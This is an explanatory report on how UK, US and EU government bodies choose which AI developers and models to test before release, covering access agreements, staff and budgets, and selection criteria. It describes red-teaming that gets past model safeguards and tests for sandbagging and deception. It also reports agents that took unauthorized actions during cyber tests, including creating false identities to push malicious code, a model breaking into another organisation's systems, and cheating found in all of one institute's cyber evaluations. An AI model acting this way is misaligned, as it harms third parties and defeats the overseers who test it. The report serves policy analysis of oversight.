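# How government AI safety institutes choose which developers and models to test before release

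## Government testing bodies and what they do before a model is released

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines an AI model before its developer releases it to the public or to customers. Three government bodies examine advanced models or have the power to do so: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office. They focus mainly on general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can handle tasks as different as debugging a program and explaining a laboratory protocol.

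Developers release more of these models than governments can examine. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI then called itself, said three months after its launch that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. Each body therefore has to choose which models to test, and its choice depends on what companies are willing to show it and what it can legally demand.

### The Bletchley commitment

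Government testing of AI models before release dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. On 2 November 2023, ten national governments and the European Union met leading AI companies there to discuss testing. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It lists no Chinese company or government.

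The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that someone outside the company carries out these tests. The UK government (2023) called this a plan that countries and companies had agreed in its press release that day. The statement is looser than that suggests, because it names no model, sets no deadline for companies to hand one over and includes no penalty for refusing.

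It also ties each government's role mainly to models developed in its own country, which is awkward for Britain. Most advanced models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it can no longer take access for granted.

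### What each body is and what it can demand

Britain launched UK AISI at the summit as its contribution to the testing effort, inside what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute's jobs were to evaluate advanced systems, research safety, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. It took its present name on 14 February 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI policy, says the change widened the institute's mandate from evaluating "frontier" models, the most capable ones at a given time, to also covering AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI.

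In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). A second UK government announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, specifies that it is in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

The institute has not gained legal powers by being closer to the Prime Minister. It is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to share a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory access as one of ten gaps in the British framework. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or action when the government's assessment of it differs from the company's. Ministers have kept the option of legislation open without promising it. Kanishka Narayan, the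 minister for AI, defended the voluntary system over the summer but did not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In a September letter to the committee's chair, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the Prime Minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office announcement *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

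The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and shifted its mission toward industry and national security. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. One purpose of its agreements with developers is now to understand where the United States stands in international AI competition.

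Developers voluntarily give CAISI and UK AISI access to unreleased models. Since June 2026, the US government has also been building a separate voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", which are those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Rozen reported in August that the administration had settled the details of the tests (*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026).

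The AI Office differs from both because it enforces a law, the EU AI Act. The Commission created the Office in early 2024 within its department for digital policy. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the large-scale risks that their models create. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations falls into this class. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

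The AI Office can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that its first tool is technical discussions with providers, and that it reserves the formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

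### What a test examines

UK AISI has described its methods at some length but keeps the details confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests. Its original programme had four areas. For misuse, it tests whether a model makes it easier to carry out a cyberattack or cause harm with chemical or biological agents. For autonomous systems, it tests whether a model can act for long stretches with little supervision, copy itself online or deceive people. It also studies effects on society, such as persuasion and bad advice, and tests safeguards.

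Safeguards are measures a developer uses to keep users from accessing a model's harmful abilities. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, or add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. By 2025 the AI Security Institute was also testing for early signs of self-replication and for "sandbagging", when a model performs below its real ability during an evaluation.

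The test that needs the fewest resources is a set of automatically marked questions. In one early exercise, the institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such scores measure knowledge and give only a rough idea of whether a person could do anything dangerous with the answers, so the institute uses them mainly to decide which areas to investigate further.

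Other tests come closer to real use. In an agent evaluation, testers connect the model to software tools and give it a task with many steps. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a target computer system and find a hidden item, which makes success easy to score. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to draw harmful help out of the model or get past its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. These studies come closest to answering the question governments care about, but they are too slow for the institute to run in every field.

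Testers measure both what a model can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. Capabilities are much easier to measure with the safeguards off, so developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other parts of the government taking part. An outsider who buys ordinary access has to break the safeguards before measuring the model's capabilities, though this may be easy. When the British institute and the firm Faculty AI tried it in 2023 on the models of the day, basic prompting defeated the safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours.

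Tests without safeguards can produce alarming results that need careful interpretation. In July 2026 UK AISI ran cyber tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access allowed and the developers' cyber classifiers disabled. eWEEK reports that the agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent created false identities online and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute identified no real-world harm. The episode is good evidence of what the models could attempt under those conditions, but much weaker evidence about the product customers buy, which has its classifiers switched on.

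Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities, and this error is harder to detect. A model may have abilities that testers fail to bring out because doing so would take better prompts, further training or additional software. The AI Security Institute acknowledges in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has a long way to go before it can claim to measure the most that a determined user could achieve. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the institute does not certify any system as safe.

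### Who decides on release, and what release means

After testing a model, UK AISI and CAISI give their findings to the developer, who may then strengthen the safeguards. The developer decides whether to release the model. EU law also leaves the initial decision to the provider, since it requires no licence for a general-purpose model, but the AI Office can later order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

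Such an order has little effect on an open-weight model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone download the model, run it and alter it, including its safeguards. The developer can take down its own download page but cannot recall copies already downloaded. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for these models than for those that customers can reach only through the company's servers. Yet many developers of open-weight models are Chinese and took no part in the Bletchley commitment.

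A test just before public release may also come too late for risks from a company's internal use of a model. A company can use a finished model inside its own business, for instance to write software or conduct research, well before it offers the model to anyone else. UK AISI warned in a letter that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. The Prime Minister read the letter to MPs on 30 November 2026, and Byrne (2026) quotes it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists insufficient controls on internal use as another of its ten gaps.

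### The four steps of selection

To select a model for testing, a government body has to learn that the model exists, obtain access to it, decide to test it and decide how thoroughly. A model can drop out at any of these four steps, and the reasons differ among the three systems.

Testing bodies can struggle to learn that a model exists, because a company can train one for months without announcing it publicly. EU law requires providers to notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Developers have no such duty to notify UK AISI or CAISI, which rely on what developers tell them. If they first hear of a model from its launch announcement, it is too late to test it before release.

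The British and American bodies need an access agreement, in which a developer voluntarily lets them test its models, to test a model before release. The AI Office can instead make a formal request for access and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. All three can test a model without the developer's consent after release if it is on sale or free to download, but it is then too late to influence the release, and they usually have to test commercial products with the safeguards in place.

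Institutes must choose which models to test before anyone has measured how dangerous they are, so they have to estimate the danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has said that it estimates the risk that a system has harmful capabilities, using inputs such as training compute and how accessible the system will be. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a convenient guide because the developer knows the figure early and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. AISI acknowledges that the method is imperfect and could miss systems that pose a risk.

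The EU also uses compute, but only to define a legal class of models, from which the AI Office picks those it wants to examine. The newer American scheme selects models by their cyber capability. Outsiders cannot check how officials apply this criterion because the threshold is classified and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework itself was still unpublished in September.

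UK AISI has set out a three-tier pilot system for deciding how deeply to test a model. Automated tests, which take a few days, check for warning signs across many areas. If they suggest a relevant jump in ability, the institute spends one or two weeks on manual testing, including some expert red-teaming. A large jump or a worrying result at that stage leads to several weeks of intensive study, which may include human uplift trials. This system saves effort but depends heavily on the first tier, because the deeper tests may never take place if the automated ones miss a dangerous ability. The institute itself treats the reliability of the lighter tests as an open question.

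CAISI's May announcement includes no comparable scale, and the White House official Rozen quotes did not immediately explain what metrics the new cyber tests would use. The AI Office can move from discussion to requesting information, and then to evaluating the model itself, if it finds the provider's answers unsatisfactory.

The depth of testing also depends on how often a body retests the same model. Developers keep changing their products after launch, for example by adding web search, longer inputs or further training for a particular field, and outsiders find new ways to draw out a model's abilities. UK AISI considers it better to test repeatedly at such points than only once before release, though each retest takes staff time away from other models.

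## Voluntary agreements and which developers give access

UK AISI and CAISI depend on access agreements, so companies decide which models are available for testing before either body considers how risky a model might be. NIST has announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta is the best-known developer without an announced agreement, though its position is less clear than it appears from the headlines.

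### How a developer enters a testing programme

In the publicly known cases, the government usually approached developers first. British ministers brought the companies to Bletchley in 2023. The first American agreements built on voluntary commitments that developers had already made to the Biden administration, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. A developer can presumably also approach the government first, since CAISI is industry's official point of contact for testing.

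Smaller companies seem to find it harder to give governments access to their models. In August 2026 the White House presented its separate scheme for reviewing the most capable models, and only a handful of companies attended the briefing, according to a source quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

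The two sides then sign a memorandum of understanding, which records what each intends to do and is usually not legally enforceable. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed one with the US institute in August 2024. Under these memoranda, the institute was to receive access to "major new models" before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also study together how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks.

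NIST's announcement does not define a major model or give a minimum period for testing. A company could decide that an update was minor, or deliver a model three days before launch, and still comply with the agreement as publicly described. The memoranda may be stricter, but NIST did not include their text in the announcement.

Next the developer provides the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives an example from the company's own tests, which used up to three versions of the model: the complete product, the trained model without the product's filters, and a "helpful-only" variant that had never gone through refusal training. Meta used the helpful-only variant to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities where the released version might refuse to answer. NIST says only that CAISI "frequently" gets versions with weaker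 safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell which evaluations used them.

Under the August scheme, officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Testers then examine a model very close to the one customers will get. But a late submission leaves the developer little time to fix any problems they find, and its own staff may have been using the model for months before testing.

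Much of the work is secret. Classified settings presumably let CAISI's evaluators use knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that they could not show to a company. Officials from several agencies also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. Secrecy makes it easier for a company to share an unannounced product, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company shared a particular model.

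The developer may get advice along with the findings. In 2024 the US institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements".

Neither NIST announcement mentions a notice period or a penalty for leaving. A developer probably doesn't need a formal right to withdraw, because it can decline to supply its next model. It might also stop giving access under pressure from another government. Britain lost access for 17 days in September 2026 after a request from the White House.

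### The American agreements from 2024 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute announced its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, then its director, called them "just the start". NIST next announced signatories twenty months later. By then the administration had changed, and the institute had a new name and mission.

The two original agreements continued after the change, with revised terms. In May 2026 a spokesperson said they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Neither Axios nor NIST dates the renegotiation or lists the clauses that changed.

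The emphasis of NIST's public descriptions shifted from safe and trustworthy AI, exploratory research and "a range of risk areas" in 2024 to national security, classified testing and international competition in 2026. A developer that signed in 2024 to work on safety in general now has a partner most interested in how its models could help an attacker or a rival state.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover evaluations before release, assessments after release and what NIST calls targeted research. The day before the announcement, news reports had said that the administration was considering closer oversight of AI, possibly including clearance of new models before release. The companies therefore had an obvious reason to prefer an agreement they could help write, though the timing doesn't prove that they signed to head off stricter oversight.

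At the time, Chris Fall had only recently become CAISI's director. His predecessor, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had reportedly been pushed out after four days.

In the May announcement, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. This is the only figure it has given for the scale of the work. The count may include several evaluations of the same model. It may also include models that were already public, since the preceding sentence in the announcement mentions testing both before and after release. CAISI has published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example. The figure shows that CAISI has an active testing programme, but not what share of the signatories' new models it saw before launch, which one would need to know to judge the agreements.

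### British agreements

At Bletchley, Britain obtained a general promise from a group of companies, but turning that promise into tests took time. Six months later, the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) mentioned one test of a frontier model before deployment, without naming the model or its developer. It also described "real engagement" from leading companies on testing before release. That spring, the institute ran a larger exercise on publicly available models, which required no access agreement.

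The British government later signed memoranda of understanding with individual companies, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Both are broad statements about using AI in public services and the economy, and the institute's work is one of several items they cover. Google DeepMind signed a memorandum with the institute in December 2025 that mainly concerns joint safety research. Microsoft has a British agreement parallel to its American one, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

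The published memoranda do not reliably show which developers give access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on evaluations that began in November 2023, more than a year before the first memorandum. A developer may therefore give access without a published agreement, and may also withhold a model despite having one.

The tests are better evidence of which developers give access. In its July 2026 cyber tests, the institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the classifiers off, which it could hardly have done without help from Anthropic and OpenAI. So at least these two companies were giving Britain more access than an ordinary customer can buy.

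For a time, an agreement with one government also brought a developer closer to the other. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum with each other in spring 2024, agreeing to make their testing compatible. The British institute also announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with the Americans. The interruption of September 2026 suggests that companies can no longer assume the two governments want the same thing.

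### Whether Meta has signed

Meta took part in the Bletchley commitment, and in 2024 the British institute named it among the companies that had agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. Citing a *New York Times* report, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that by June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its most capable models for federal security review. Officials had been pressing the company by email, but Meta had not publicly confirmed what the emails said.

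The company did not refuse outright. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 24 June 2026) covered the same dispute, and its title is apparently Meta's reply.

It is unclear whether Meta then signed a testing agreement with CAISI. On 4 August it attended a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others, and Nolan reports that the companies there agreed to the administration's new voluntary framework. That framework is separate from CAISI's testing agreements and has officials from several parts of the administration review models. Meta therefore appears to have accepted federal review in principle, whether or not it has signed with CAISI.

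Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, fifteen days after the report that it hoped to sign. Meta's "high risk" threshold covers models whose capabilities could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. When its staff tested the model without safeguards, they could not rule out that it reached this threshold in two fields (cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risks). They judged that the safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", and Meta released the model on that basis.

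The report's summary and its account of governance describe internal evaluations, outside red-teaming and an early release to a small group of external users. Neither mentions a government test, though this does not rule one out.

Meta announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, in October. The company says the model matches ChatGPT and Claude, but had not said whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026).

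On 15 October Meta released the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model to date. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of its internal risk framework (Chen 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). The White House framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. If so, Meta could have kept its August promise and still published these weights without federal review, even though no one can withdraw them once they are published.

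These releases are the closest public examples of a company releasing a model without an expected government test. But Meta had signed no known agreement that required one, and it may have arranged tests without publicizing them. It did use outside testers. On 5 August it disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organization's systems during a cyber evaluation run by Irregular, a private firm. A configuration error had left the model connected to the internet.

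Two days later Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking whether the company had told any federal agency about the incident and, if so, which one and when. A private firm's evaluation can be as demanding as CAISI's, but the firm works for the developer, and the government may learn of a serious result only if the developer chooses to report it.

### What developers gain and risk

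The most practical benefit for a developer is access to experts. Companies can hire some themselves, and Meta's report mentions consultants with decades of experience in biodefence. But companies cannot easily hire people who are cleared to use classified information about how hostile states build weapons or attack networks. CAISI can bring such people into an evaluation, and the developer learns about a weakness while it can still fix it quietly.

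Companies also want the credibility. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft said its partnership with CAISI was needed to build trust and confidence in advanced AI. Competitors take this effect seriously, and some people in the industry told Nolan that leaving open-weight models out of the White House framework could push customers towards closed models that look "government-approved". Testing does not necessarily mean approval, however, since UK AISI does not certify any system as safe.

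Developers also benefit from government goodwill, but it is less dependable. Officials may listen to a cooperative company when they write the rules, and companies at the 4 August meeting learned the terms of a framework that the public still could not read a month later. But cooperation did not protect Anthropic from export controls that forced it to withdraw two models in June 2026, almost two years after it signed its first agreement.

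Giving access also has drawbacks for the developer. A review under the White House scheme can take up to 30 days, a long time in a market where rivals release models every few weeks. Officials would reportedly hold a submitted model in a high-security environment, log all access in detail and limit its use by the company's own employees. Limiting employee use could hamper a developer that relies on its newest model to write software and run experiments, but it would also reduce the risks from internal use during the review.

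OpenAI and Anthropic were both unhappy with what they saw as an inconsistent approach to safety reviews, according to a report carried by ChinaTechNews, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). A company can plan more easily for a strict test whose terms it knows than for one whose terms change between releases. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the administration's approach a "de facto licensing regime", which he expects to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's policy.

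Cooperation can also bring bad publicity. When UK AISI reported the 19 unauthorized actions in its July cyber tests, it attributed 17 to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute explained that the actions came from a few connected behaviours, but the two companies whose models it had tested still appeared in the news coverage. A developer that had withheld its model would have avoided that coverage even if its model were no safer. If this happens often, voluntary testing will tend to penalize the companies that take part.

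### Does voluntary access select the wrong companies?

Critics can argue that voluntary access leads government bodies to test the companies most willing to take part, which are the ones that need testing least. A company decides whether to take part by weighing its reputation, possible delays and its relations with government, which have little to do with how dangerous its next model is. On this view, a reckless developer has the strongest reason to refuse because it has the most to lose from an outside test.

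Defenders of voluntary agreements can point out that CAISI's five partners include most of the leading American developers. According to the *New York Times*, Meta was the only major one without an agreement in June. If the most dangerous capabilities appear first in the most advanced models, agreements with these companies cover much of the risk, whatever their motives for signing.

Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 allows a rough comparison with models from companies that had signed voluntary agreements. On CyScenarioBench, a demanding test of cyber capability, Meta's model succeeded on 0.5% of attempts, against 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On ExploitGym, another cyber test, it scored 0.8%, against 14.8% for GPT-5.5. A government worried mainly about cyberattacks therefore had much more reason to examine the signatories' models than Meta's.

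The critics' argument is stronger in biology. Meta's model scored 52.0% on VCT, a test of practical virology, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 52.1%. On ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory procedures, it scored 88.0% to GPT-5.5's 78.2%. In this field, then, a company outside the arrangement had a model about as capable as one from a company inside it. Meta also reported that its model refused dangerous biological requests more reliably than GPT-5.5 did, so a company that stays outside is not necessarily careless. But Meta ran those refusal tests itself, and outside testing would be useful for checking such results.

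Officials also influence which developers sign. They pursued Meta because it was large and conspicuous, and such political pressure can correct some of the bias that the critics describe. It probably works much less well on a small company with a specialized biology model, which officials may not have heard of, and it has little influence on Chinese developers. Even among large American firms, whether "most leading developers" have signed depends on which firms are counted. Amazon Web Services joined the Bletchley commitment, but neither of NIST's announcements names Amazon as a signatory.

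The good coverage is also recent. From August 2024 until May 2026, CAISI's only announced partners were OpenAI and Anthropic, so the list of signatories would have been a much weaker defence of voluntary agreements then. That defence could weaken again, because the agreements depend on incentives that change with the administration and the market.

On balance, the critics are mostly wrong about which American companies the current agreements reach, but their argument is stronger about individual models. A company that has signed an agreement has the most reason to withhold a model whose test results would embarrass it or delay a valuable launch, and it can do that without losing its good standing as a partner. CAISI could make withholding easier to detect by publishing, after each launch, whether it had tested the model beforehand, even if it kept the results secret.

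## Testing capacity and the choice among available models

UK AISI, CAISI and the AI Office could not closely examine every new model even if developers offered them all for testing. UK AISI, for example, has roughly 100 employees, and thoroughly testing a single model can occupy its specialists for weeks. Each body therefore has to choose which of the available models to test and how much staff time to spend on each.

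### Staff, money and computing

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) at about 100 in May. The institute counts more than 100 technical staff, up from two dozen researchers in February 2024. Many of them do not test new models. The institute also studies political persuasion, productivity at work and AI-generated child abuse imagery, so the team available for any one release is probably much smaller than the total.

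Hiring is difficult because the institute competes for staff with the companies it tests. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies to work there.

The same article says the institute has £360 million of government money but does not say over what period, so the figure cannot be treated as an annual budget. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million for testing and research, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute's workload is growing too. On 30 November the Prime Minister offered its expertise to companies and other countries, and the Prime Minister's Office said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

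CAISI has far less money. The think tank IFP estimates CAISI's funds for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and roughly half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $15 million would pay for around 43 if CAISI spent nothing on computers, contractors or anything else.

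The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a "limited" CAISI would need to run basic evaluations of the most serious risks. IFP estimates that CAISI would need about $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. IFP is campaigning for a larger CAISI, and its $84 million estimate includes work on standards and diplomacy as well as testing. But Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told him in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

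Published staff figures for the AI Office differ mainly because they count different things. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the evaluation unit when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official put the whole Office at 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the two teams together at 71. Fewer than 40 people therefore work in the unit that deals with the risks of the most advanced models, and about twice as many work on enforcement if the compliance lawyers and policy staff are included.

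The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. That would still leave it well short of the target set by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Spending on computing is harder to compare because neither the Treasury's announcement nor the reports on the AI Office give a separate figure for it. IFP's model budget for CAISI sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or between $5 million and $6 million of the $84 million. If that is about right, a testing body spends most of its money on people.

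### How long a test can take

The public descriptions of the access agreements give no standard length for a testing window. Under the White House scheme, a review can last up to 30 days. Taking a model through all three stages of UK AISI's pilot system, from automated tests to intensive study, would need more than a month. Testers are therefore most likely to run out of time on the models that most need intensive study.

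The institute can work much faster when it has to. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to test the model's safety, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Testing may have begun before the announcement, so it may have taken longer than six days. The published evaluation also focused on cyber capabilities, which is a narrower task than testing for every risk in the institute's programme.

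Waiting for access can take longer than testing. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September 2026. But it got access to Anthropic's Mythos models five months after the April announcement, and more than three months after Anthropic agreed to it in principle, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

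AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that evaluations are taking more time and money to run, while rapid model releases leave less time to run them.

### Which parts of a test are expensive

Automated question sets take the least effort of any part of testing, because testers write the questions once and a program puts them to each new model. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice guide from an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, distinguishes multiple-choice questions from open-ended ones. A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by checking which option the model picked. An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, so a person or a model has to judge the reply. In its spring 2024 tests, AISI had a language model grade some of the replies and, where necessary, compared the model's marks with those of human graders on a sample (AISI, 2024).

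Even these tests can involve a great deal of computing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each. If testers ask each question five times, because a model's answers can vary, they need a million requests per model. But the requests run without supervision, so the same small team can test ten models almost as easily as one.

Writing good tests costs more than running them. IFP budgets $24.6 million a year for CAISI to develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field. It expects a finished test to last many years before it needs a major update. That looks optimistic, because scores on UK AISI's microbiology questions rose quickly, and a question set can't be used to compare models once most of them answer nearly everything correctly.

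Agent tasks are much more expensive to run. One of UK AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Some of the most demanding evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Pilditch notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens.

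A testing body could save money by limiting how many tokens an agent may use, but UK AISI has found that tests with fixed limits can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. An agent that fails at the limit might have succeeded with a larger budget, which a determined attacker could pay for, so tests with low limits tend to make a model look safer than it is.

Agent tests also take up staff time after the runs finish. Evaluators have to read long records of what the agent did, partly to check that a success was genuine. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators cannot tell from a score alone whether a flaw in the test may have raised it or a badly chosen set of tools may have lowered it. Securing the tests adds further work. After its agents acted against real people and organisations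 during the July tests, the institute changed the environment in which it runs dangerous evaluations, and in October it said some of this work was unfinished.

Expert red-teaming depends on people who are hard to replace, and the time it takes varies by model. The New York Times reported that UK AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Automation is reducing some of this work. The team now uses algorithms that send a chatbot thousands of prompts, and in February 2026 the institute described an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems. But an expert still has to judge whether the answers obtained this way would work in a laboratory.

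Human uplift studies are the slowest, because testers have to recruit participants and compare those who use the model with those who don't. In an early project, UK AISI and the security firm Trail of Bits used a quicker method. They divided a cyberattack into separate tasks and had experts judge how well language models performed each one. They concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. But they had not measured how novices performed without a model, so they could not tell how much difference the models made.

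An institute can put automated questions to almost any model it can reach, but agent tests, red-teaming and human studies require enough resources that it has to choose which models to use them on. In spring 2024, UK AISI was already running some of its tests only on the most capable models.

### UK AISI's published criteria

In February 2024, UK AISI published a short explanation of how it chooses models, which is still the clearest such public statement from any of the three bodies. It selects models by estimating the risk that a system has harmful capabilities, "using inputs such as compute used for training, as well as expected accessibility". It focuses on the most advanced systems and considers both openly released models and those whose developers restrict access. The institute described compute and accessibility as proxies and said it intended to develop more rigorous estimates in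 time.

Training compute is a rough proxy for how much harm a model could help someone do, and accessibility affects how many people could use it that way. A moderately capable model that anyone can download might therefore deserve testing before a stronger one that only a few vetted companies can use.

The institute did not say how it would weigh one proxy against the other, how much compute would qualify a model for testing, or what it meant by accessibility. Two officials could apply the criteria honestly and draw up different lists of models to test. This vagueness has some advantages. Without a fixed threshold, a developer cannot avoid testing by keeping its model just below it, and the institute can respond to a surprising model without first changing a rule. But outsiders cannot check whether the institute followed its own criteria in any particular case.

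The institute also may not know how much compute a developer used to train a model. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. A developer could disclose its total compute without revealing anything else about its methods, but if it doesn't, the institute has to rely on outside estimates. Compute is then least reliable as a proxy when the developer is secretive, and the institute already knows least about such developers' models.

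The institute has not publicly described the more rigorous method it promised, and it does not appear to have replaced these criteria. In an October 2024 post on early lessons, it discussed which systems outside evaluators should test and when, but presented its ideas as the start of a conversation. The AI Security Institute published a research agenda in May 2025, and its blog, which lists posts up to late October 2026, includes no newer statement on selecting models. Its staff may well use better estimates internally, since after three years of testing they have results from earlier models by the same developers, which are probably a better guide to the next model than compute alone.

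### Which models the institute has tested

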